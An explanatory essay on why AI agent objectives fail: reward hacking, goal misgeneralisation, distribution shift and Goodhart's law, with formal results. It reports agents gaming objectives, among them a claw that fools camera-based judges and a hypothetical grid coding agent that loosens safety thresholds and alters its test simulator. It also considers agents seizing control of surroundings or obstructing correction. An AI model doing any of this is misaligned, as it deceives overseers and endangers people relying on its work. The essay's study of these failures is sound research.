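# Specified objectives for AI agents and why they fail when conditions change

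## Objectives, training conditions and what changes after training

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. It may steer a boat in a video game, move a robot arm or edit the files of a software project. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Developers rarely write a modern agent's policy by hand. They use a learning algorithm to search for one, so they must supply a criterion of success that a computer can apply repeatedly without human input. An agent can do very well by this criterion and still cause harm, most often when conditions differ from those its developers had in mind.

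The *intended goal* is what the people who set the task want, whether or not they can write it down. The *specified objective* is the explicit criterion they give the agent, such as a score in a game or a set of tests that its code must pass. It usually uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the intended goal. The *grader* is the test, program or model that decides whether an agent's work counts as success.

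Much of the research on the subject comes from reinforcement learning, where the specified objective is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes. It is usually written R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. During training, the agent repeatedly acts and collects rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to larger total rewards become more likely. The result is a policy that earned a lot of reward in the situations that came up during training. The training process does not include the intended goal or any other situations.

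OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent that the company trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

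The learning algorithm had worked as it should. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of looking at such a result. It can be a good sign to someone testing learning algorithms, because the agent found a new way to reach its objective, but not to someone who wants a boat that races. Scoring highly on the specified objective without achieving the intended goal is called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. For people who play to win the race, score and progress presumably go up together, since the targets lie along the route. The algorithm searched only for points, and that objective didn't require it to race.

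### Where the error enters

The error in CoastRunners was in the objective itself. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it, which is fairly difficult, the agent flipped it over so that the bottom face pointed upwards. A better reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

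The Lego reward was precise, though, because two people measuring the height of that face would have agreed on it. A rule is precise if it leaves no doubt about what counts, and correct if it matches the intended goal, so a designer can write a precise rule that is incorrect. The loose instruction "put the red block on the blue one" came closer to the intended goal than the formula did. The capital and risk targets that banks worked to before 2008 were precise in the same sense. Krakovna and colleagues add that correctness matters more as learning algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may never find the loophole that a strong one does.

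People often recognise a good result more easily than they can describe one, so developers also learn objectives from human judgements. People judge samples of an agent's behaviour, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those judgements, then train the agent against that model. The judges can be mistaken. In one experiment, an agent meant to grasp a ball held its claw between the ball and the camera, and the human judges took this for a grasp and rewarded it. The reward model can also generalise badly beyond the judgements it learned from. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites language models whose texts scored very highly under the learned reward function but badly with human raters. Further feedback can correct a reward model that generalises badly, but it would do little for the grasping task if the extra judges looked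 through the same camera.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the objective and the feedback are both right, because training selects behaviour that scores well in the training situations, and more than one goal can produce such behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on game levels where a coin always lay at the end. The agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. More generally, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a neural network's parameters can both perform well on the training data and differ on later data. Which of them training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and on accidents such as the random values from which training started.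 Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the objective only in training. By "goal", Shah and colleagues mean that an observer can view the behaviour as solving some task well, and they do not require that the network contain a desire or any representation of the goal.

DeepMind researchers distinguish three kinds of specification, according to Analytics India Magazine. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want, the *design specification* is the blueprint they build from, and the *revealed specification* is how the system behaves. A badly written reward function or a faulty reward model creates a gap between the ideal and design specifications, while goal misgeneralisation creates one between the design and revealed specifications. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that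 both gaps can occur in the same system, when people specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises it badly. A developer who sees only the bad behaviour doesn't know what to repair, because rewriting the reward function won't fix an agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct one.

### What changes after training

An agent with the wrong goal can appear to work perfectly as long as conditions stay as they were in training. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe two common forms, where x is the input a system receives and y is what it has to predict. In covariate shift, P(x) changes, so some inputs become more or less frequent. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input goes with a different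 outcome. Some shift is hard to avoid for machines in the physical world. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) gives the examples of people who interfere, materials that a robot's limbs cannot handle, and mechanical wear.

Shifts also differ in their cause, and sometimes the world changes by itself. When COVID-19 reached the United States, many hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that warns staff of possible sepsis. The model predicts and does not act, but the problem is the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The number of alerts per day rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals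 had 35 per cent fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. Wong and colleagues point out that cancelled elective surgery had left the hospitals with sicker patients on average, which can explain the higher share. They did not measure accuracy, so their figures show that the model's inputs changed but not whether its predictions got worse.

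In other cases the agent itself, as it gets better at the task, creates conditions that its earlier experience did not cover. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earned reward by chopping trees. The more trees were left, the faster they grew back, and once they were gone they hardly grew back at all. The agent learned as it went, and the world was never reset. At first it chopped clumsily, so trees stayed plentiful and every improvement brought more reward. This experience fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well, because the agent had never run short of trees. Once it became good at chopping, in most runs it cleared the forest completely and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. In versions where the minimum regrowth rate was zero, the trees died out permanently.

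Krueger and colleagues call a shift of this kind auto-induced, and they focus largely on recommendation systems. If a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can score higher by getting better at prediction or by ending up with readers who are easier to predict. For instance, inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away. Krueger and colleagues don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves, since a device that warns drivers of a coming collision is meant to make its own predictions false.

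Other parties can also deliberately adapt to the target. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game in which a player called Jury designs a classifier and a player called Contestant, who knows something about it, may alter his attributes to get a better verdict, though altering them lowers his payoff. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a version of this game with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and offered some of them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it guessed from this that they were high earners. The rule behind the guess was derived from data on people who had no reason to change how they used their phones. With standard learning methods, predictive performance fell by 23 per cent on average when participants learned the details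 of the rule. These participants were openly invited to game the app, so the figure is weak evidence of how many ordinary borrowers would do the same, although Björkegren and colleagues report that borrowers from real digital lenders do learn which behaviour raises their credit limits. The drop in performance is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

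Adaptation is not always deceptive. An exam may lead students to learn the material, which raises both their marks and their knowledge. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between changing a feature that causes the outcome, which can improve the outcome itself, and changing a feature that is only correlated with the outcome, which shifts the relationship between the two.

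What developers can do about a shift depends on its cause. A hospital that meets a new disease can try retraining its model on recent patients, since the disease will not respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle that arises when people do respond. Developers fit a model, its deployment changes the population, and the model then has to work on the changed population. Data from before the release cannot contain that response. Retraining may only start another round of the cycle, and in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining could converge slowly or not at all.

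### Losing competence and keeping it

When conditions change, an agent may lose its competence, or keep it and use it to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape full of obstacles, in an order it did not know beforehand. It received positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting an incorrect one. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took an incorrect order, the agent followed that bot through the obstacles as skilfully as before and accumulated more and more negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. It would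 have scored higher by doing nothing or moving at random, which usually brings a reward of 0 or 1.

The general reason, according to Langosco and colleagues, is that incompetence leads to accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, including ones that an incompetent agent would not reach by accident. This claim concerns the worst possible outcomes and doesn't imply that incompetence is safe. If an agent drives a car or doses a drug, freezing or acting at random could be just as deadly.

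Ordinary technical progress can also make competent failure worse. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts each action's outcome and one that estimates the reward of that outcome. Better predictions reduce blunders, but they also lead the agent more reliably to the wrong result if the reward estimates are systematically off. A developer who responds to a failure in new conditions by making the agent more capable is assuming that it failed for lack of competence.

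*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralisation to be weak at the time, even though distribution shift is common. It noted that in real settings a wrong goal will often cause the system to fail at its task, and argued that developers are unlikely to deploy systems whose goals are badly and visibly wrong. This argument is reasonable for failures that appear in testing, but it is weaker for a goal that differs from the intended one only in conditions that the tests left out.

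## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The reward in the Lego task left out which way up the block should be, so the agent could earn it by turning the block over. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, makes the general point that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. This claim doesn't specify when this happens or how much is lost. Later work gives fairly demanding conditions under which the loss is certain.

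### Why omitted features fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who can change the world only through a robot. The world has L features that matter to the person, and a state s lists the amount of each. The person's utility U(s) rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every feature. Each feature has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person gives the robot a proxy that includes only J of the features, where J < L, and the robot increases this proxy as far as possible. The proxy may measure those J features perfectly, so that its only fault is leaving out the others.

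Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every unnamed feature ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise a named feature. The proxy would go up, because it rises with the named feature and doesn't depend on the unnamed one. The state would therefore not yet be the best one by the proxy, and the process would not have stopped there. This happens even if the robot has no aim that concerns the unnamed feature, because the feature takes up resources the robot can use elsewhere.

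For example, suppose two features, s and c, share 100 units of a resource. Their value to the person is √s + √c, so each additional unit of a feature adds less value than the one before. The objective includes only s. At the start, s has 16 units, c has 64, and 20 are unused.

| Stage | s | c | Idle | Value (√s + √c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 64 | 20 | 12 |
| Idle units used | 36 | 64 | 0 | 14 |
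| Best possible division | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Value back at its starting level | 94.9 | 5.1 | 0 | 12 |
| End of optimisation | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first step does no harm, because the agent can raise s using the idle units without touching c. After that it has to take units from c. This helps slightly at first, since s is the scarcer of the two, but once s passes 50, each transfer leaves the person worse off than before it. Most of the damage comes late. When s reaches 90, the person is still better off than at the start, but the transfer of the last unit from c alone makes them worse off by nearly a full point. The specified objective rises the whole way, from 16 to 100, so the turning point can't be seen in the score.

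Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the first theorem does not by itself imply any harm. If the value were s + c/2, every unit moved from c to s would be a gain, and the best possible state would have nothing left of c. In the example, the harm comes from the square roots, which make the last units of c very valuable.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which harm is guaranteed. The main one is that, for any level of value u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, optimising any proxy that omits a feature brings value down to u or below, however low u is, provided that the omitted feature's floor is low enough. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, one can construct an incomplete proxy and a route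 by which the robot fully optimises it while value keeps returning to some fixed level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise this as the person ending up "arbitrarily worse off", but in any particular world the loss is limited. Each feature has a fixed floor, and value cannot fall below its level when every feature is at its floor. In the example, c cannot go below zero, so the loss stops at 10. The theorem predicts a disaster only where an omitted feature can fall very far. A firm's debts, for instance, can keep growing, while its stock of spare parts can fall only to zero.

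The model also assumes that all features compete for the same limited resources. In practice, improving a named feature can also improve one that the objective omits. If a school is judged only on reading, its history marks may improve too, because the pupils can now read the textbooks. That benefit may end if the school starts cutting history lessons to make time for more reading.

### Which features get left out

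Designers tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, which is easy to measure; the quality of users' engagement and the diversity of the content, which are costly to measure; and the well-being of the community, which is extremely difficult to measure. Value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space.

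Value would be highest, at 20, with each feature at 5. If no feature can fall below zero, a system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. This happens whichever two features the designer names, so choosing the measures more carefully would not have prevented it.

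A well-chosen objective can become a bad one because the agent's own actions change the conditions that made it good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a feature as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the value gained per unit of resources when the agent puts slightly more into that feature. In the example with 100 units, the sensitivity of s is 1/(2√s) and that of c is 1/(2√c). These start at 0.125 and 0.0625, so a designer who can include only one feature in the objective should choose s. As the agent moves resources from c to s, the two sensitivities become equal at 50 units each, and by the time c is down to one unit, its sensitivity is about ten times that of s.

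This suggests changing the objective as the state changes. In an extended version of the model, the person checks the state at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. But a robot that can waste resources might destroy a large amount of an unnamed feature for a tiny gain in a named one before the person can react. The only policy with a guaranteed result is then to switch the robot off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from unnamed features only what it puts into named ones. If the proxy names the J most sensitive features, an efficient robot is sure to raise value as long as the state stays within some neighbourhood of its starting point. The person has to supply a new proxy before the state leaves that neighbourhood. In the two-feature example, the person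 would name s until both features reached 50 and then stop the robot.

The guarantee holds only if the person knows which features matter most at each moment, the robot works slowly compared with that person's reactions, and the robot does not obstruct the correction. An alternative is to forbid the robot to touch anything unnamed. In the example, this would stop it at 36 and 64, for a value of 14, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Economists recognize the same gap in contracts that cannot provide for every event.

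### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Designers can usually repair an omission once they notice it, and enough repairs might make an objective safe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information a safe objective would need. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score only outcomes, and contrast them with *deontological* objectives, which judge an agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it also leaves the agent free to use methods the designer never thought of.

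Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected value of a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, useless and harmless. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected value when an extremely capable agent optimises a reward function that contains no such information, such as an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. That agent would do everything it could to produce scenes with high scores, and these might look nothing like the world people know. Marklund and colleagues consider cases where, on a scale from −1 to 1, the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They choose a safety threshold V† between the two and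 call any performance below it catastrophic. For an electricity company considering a coding agent, the contemporary value is that of the grid as people run it today, so a serious blackout could count as a catastrophe.

Suppose that an agent knows its environment, maximises a proxy r̂ exactly, and still performs at or above the threshold. Under further conditions, Marklund and colleagues prove that

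I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here r* is the designer's true reward function, and I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information about r* that the proxy contains. Designers have to supply at least that many bits, for instance as a set of human judgements. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is p. The function d takes two probabilities and gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between yes-or-no events with those probabilities, which grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero. The standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case is σ̄.

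The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, and only one group will turn out to be reachable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. Since the designer wrote the proxy without knowing which group it would be, a safe outcome must have the highest score in most of the groups. The model treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so getting one group right doesn't help with the others. The total number of bits is therefore the number for one group multiplied by 1/p. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists one safe outcome after another in case the earlier ones are out of reach.

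Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the values assumed. If V† is 0.5, the second probability is 0.001 and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the bound is about 4 bits times a million, or half a megabyte, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of terabytes.

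This estimate seems hasty. On their own account, the first factor reflects how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough, however long the records are. The figure reaches terabytes only if safe records are as rare among all possible records as sensible text is among random strings of letters. That may be true, but much of the rarity would then come from what the world ordinarily looks like, which an agent can learn by observation, without the designer's help.

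Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of this failure, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Both changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch any single failure, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

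### Testing the premises

Marklund and colleagues assume that, once the true reward function is given, the proxy is independent of the environment. The designer may know a great deal about what is desirable, but the proxy carries no additional information about what will be possible. Real designers do have such information. An engineer who writes an objective for grid software knows roughly which faults occur and which settings a program can reach, and can concentrate on those. Human judgements also carry this information, because people usually judge samples of what an agent did in some environment, which show the outcomes that occur there. Each bit a designer uses on likely outcomes is worth more than one spread over all conceivable outcomes, so the bound need not hold for a designer with this information.

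The reply to this objection is that designers know the environment only as present agents and people can affect it. A much more capable agent could reach outcomes that nobody has sampled or imagined, and for those the proxy would be close to independent of what is attainable. The premise therefore becomes more plausible the more the agent can do beyond what designers have observed. It fits today's supervised coding assistant poorly, so it doesn't justify Marklund and colleagues' statement that their results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development.

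They also assume that what people value is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful for a similar reason. People formed their preferences in the world as it is, and they tend to value things they can sometimes get.

The third assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent cannot generalise from one to another. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and relax it by sorting outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell. The attainability of a cell then replaces the attainability of a single outcome. They argue that this hardly lowers the bound if similar outcomes are equally attainable, so that an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. But broad cells don't behave this way. "Every hospital keeps its power" covers an enormous number of possible records, and a competent agent can nearly always bring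 about one of them, even though any particular record is extremely unlikely. The attainability of such a cell is close to one, and the factor of millions or billions disappears. The theorem leaves open the empirical question of how far a learned objective can rely on such broad categories, and whether they still mean the same thing in strange conditions.

Finally, the designer fixes the objective once, before the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues say this is clearly not the best arrangement. A designer who can revise the objective can respond to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn from the environment itself what the designer wants. They leave the question of when such updating prevents a catastrophe to future work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give part of an answer by showing that updating works in their model if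 the robot is efficient and slow. An agent that can do irreversible damage between two corrections is in much the same position as one with a fixed objective.

The theorem also does not directly cover the usual way of releasing a system. Developers often train an agent by reinforcement learning, stop early and freeze its parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a system is not explicitly optimising an objective that scores outcomes when people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

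### Limited capability

An objective that would be catastrophic for a perfect optimiser can still be useful to a weaker one. Marklund and colleagues show this by letting the agent choose a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is spread evenly over the best uninformed policies and the KL term measures how far the agent has moved away from them. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When it is zero the agent stays at P₀, and as it grows the agent approaches the perfect maximiser of the earlier theorem.

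They prove that for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that number and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in their true value. They call the result Goldilocks' law. The proof uses a proxy made of a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Because the noise favours good and bad policies equally, a slight shift towards policies that score well is, on average, a shift towards policies that are better. High pressure is dangerous because the agent can then search out the outcomes whose scores the noise raises most. In the two-feature example, value likewise rises from 12 to about 14.1 and then drops to 10.

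The result shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable pressure exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or to predict how large the benefit will be. It also relies on noise that is unrelated to what people want. If a proxy is systematically wrong, for instance because it counts things people dislike as improvements, even light pressure could make things worse. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping an agent's policy close to an earlier one or stopping training early, but both measures also limit what the agent can achieve.

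### Unpredictability and the thermostat

A more sweeping argument is that chaos makes a complete objective impossible. Weather, markets and power grids have many interacting parts, and small errors in measuring their present state grow until forecasts become useless. When a forecast fails, designers often cannot tell whether they left out an important variable or measured a known one too roughly, so they cannot establish which variables an objective should include. On this argument, any agent trained by reinforcement learning will eventually game its goal, because it optimises only what its reward function covers. A trading agent told to maximise profit, for instance, might adopt strategies whose harm nobody could have foreseen.

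A thermostat is a counterexample to the claim that a safe objective requires overcoming unpredictability. Its owner can set the goal at 20 degrees without knowing next month's temperatures, because the owner can say clearly what matters. Perfect forecasts would not solve the problem either, since people would still lack a reliable way to state everything they care about. Defenders of the argument answer that they mean advanced, general-purpose systems, and that overcoming unpredictability is necessary for a safe objective but not sufficient. The thermostat shows that it isn't necessary in every case, because a simple rule can sometimes sort all possible futures correctly without anyone predicting which will occur.

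Unpredictability matters when no simple rule is available, because a designer who doesn't know which situations an agent will meet has to provide for all of them instead of judging only the few that will occur. The factor 1/p in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues comes from the same reasoning. Uncertainty about the future multiplies the work of specifying an objective whose separate parts are already hard to specify, but it adds no work to setting a thermostat, which follows a simple rule.

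The thermostat is a less reassuring model for a powerful agent, though. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that is supposed to keep the production of widgets, v, at the ordinary level of 15 and receives a reward of −(v − 15)². If production varies at random, the expected reward is

−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

The agent can bring the second term to zero by doing its job in the normal way. But the first term also rewards it for making production steadier than a factory normally needs, for example by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. So even with a modest target, the agent has a reason to control its surroundings. The gain is limited because variance cannot fall below zero. If ordinary production has a variance of 1, perfect control adds at most one point to the agent's score, and even a small penalty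 for using extra resources or interfering could outweigh that. The objective as written has no such penalty, so the danger again comes from what it omits. A household thermostat has the same kind of objective and causes no trouble, largely because it can only switch the heating on and off.

Another reply to the argument from chaos is that designers can specify a decision rule instead of ranking future outcomes. They might define a good agent as one that does what they would want if they were in its place and knew what it knew. They don't have to forecast anything to write this rule, and the agent would apply it using the best information available at the time. Defenders of the argument object that even this information may be too poor, and that the rule works only for actions whose effects can be forecast reliably. Long-term goals would have to be divided into short steps, which may not be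 possible. This objection shows that an agent with good aims can make mistakes, as a careful human investor can, but not that it would exploit a gap in its objective.

The decision rule is hard to implement because a computer cannot check "what the designers would want". In practice, developers would have to learn it from examples, with the same risks as a reward model. A less ambitious rule would forbid certain kinds of action whatever their results. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that such motives need not resemble human ethics in detail, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the agent actually meets. It concedes that an agent that also has long-term aims may look for the nearest harmful strategy that its rules do not forbid. A designer who writes such rules may therefore still leave something out, now from a list of forbidden actions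 instead of a list of valued features.

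## Why a good measure fails once it is optimised

An objective can also fail when it names the right thing, because its measure may follow the intended goal closely only until an agent tries to increase it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used the more familiar version in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Jon Danielsson later restated the law for the risk models that bank regulators use.

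These versions do not explain why the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The *regressional* effect arises because a high score partly reflects error. If a firm hires the applicants with the highest test scores, some will be able and some will have been lucky on the day, so on average the people it hires do less well at work than their scores suggest. This is a covariate shift, because high scores are more common among those hired than among all applicants, but a given score still goes with the same average ability. Anyone with enough earlier data could therefore have predicted the shortfall.

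The *extremal* effect arises when selection reaches scores far outside the range in which anyone observed the relation. Sometimes the relation is the same everywhere, but people learned a simplified form that is accurate only in the ordinary range, as when a gentle curve looks like a straight line. In other cases the relation differs at the extremes. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. The extremal effect is also a covariate shift, but it leads to cases with no earlier data.

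The *causal* effect occurs when someone intervenes in a system instead of choosing among the cases it produces. A firm can use wind measurements to choose a site, but if it builds many windmills there, they alter the wind and the measurements no longer apply. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without improving their learning. This is a concept shift, because the same score now goes with a different outcome.

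The *adversarial* effect is usually a concept shift too, but other parties cause it for their own ends, as the Kenyan participants did when they changed how they used their phones. Manheim and Garrabrant use a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In these cases a regulator ties an incentive to a measure, and somebody raises the measure in a way the regulator had not considered. Reinforcement learning has the same structure, with the developer as regulator and the reward as incentive.

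Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the causal effect doesn't require anyone to misunderstand the system. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, argues instead that every such failure comes from a mistaken belief about how the action, the goal and the measure affect one another. The belief may be false from the start, go out of date, or be true until the action makes it false. They disagree partly over what counts as a failure. Mateusz counts only cases in which someone who learned the result would see that a different choice had been better. A firm that understood its effect on the wind, for example, would have built fewer windmills. By that standard the regressional effect is often not a failure, since the applicant with the highest score may still be the best choice. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude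 that a model that learns from data without taking their causal structure into account can come to optimise a proxy that departs from the true goal.

### Ordinary errors and rare, enormous ones

A short calculation gives the size of the regressional effect. Let V be the true value of an option and E the error in measuring it, so that the proxy is U = V + E. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the proxy equals u, a value of v requires an error of u − v, and the probability density of that combination is proportional to

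exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − u/2)²) × exp(−u²/4).

For a given u, the last factor is constant. The other factor has the shape of a normal distribution centred on u/2, so the expected value of V given U = u is u/2. An option with a score of 6 is worth 3 on average, and the other 3 points are error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general version for normal distributions. With both means at zero, the share of the score that reflects true value is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), so if the error has four times the variance of the value, that share is one fifth.

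Optimising such a proxy yields less value than the score, but it does no harm. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 options gives an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected value of about 2.3, whereas picking by true value would give an expected value of 3.2. With a million options, picking by score raises the expected value to about 3.4.

This changes if very large errors are not rare enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with financial returns. The normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, under certain conditions, selecting ever higher scores brings the expected value back to that of an option picked at random. For example, suppose that V is standard normal as before, but the probability of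 an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1.

| Options selected | Expected V, normal errors | Expected V, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| Score of at least 20 | 10.0 | 0.15 |
| Score of at least 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, an option that scores 20 most likely has a value of 10 and an error of 10, because two fairly extreme numbers are more probable together than one very extreme number. With heavy-tailed errors, an error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 cases, while even a value above 5 occurs less than once in three million. Nearly all options that score above 20 therefore do so because of error alone, and their value is ordinary. Selecting mildly for high scores raises the value of the chosen options a little, but this gain disappears as selection gets stronger.

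The theorem assumes that V and E are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail than E. E must also be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means that when the sum of two errors is enormous, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.

An agent can run into such errors without changing its behaviour much. A *reference policy* is a trusted or ordinary way of behaving, such as that of a language model before reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues measure departures from it by the KL divergence, in units called nats. They prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. In the illustration, a policy could pick options with errors above 10,000 in one case out of 1,000 and otherwise follow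 the reference policy. This raises the average score by at least 10 and adds nothing to the average value, with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Penalties for departing from a reference policy therefore don't guarantee that an agent will avoid such errors. The proof doesn't require errors to be independent of value, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

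Kwa and colleagues prove that sufficiently strong optimisation raises expected value without limit if value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Their counterexample shows why independence matters. Value is standard normal, and the error is zero except when value lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a variance of 4. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, but very high scores come almost entirely from options in the middle band, because only those have errors. Kwa and colleagues state that expected value tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, since selection favours the top of the band, but their conclusion still holds because expected value levels off however strict the selection becomes.

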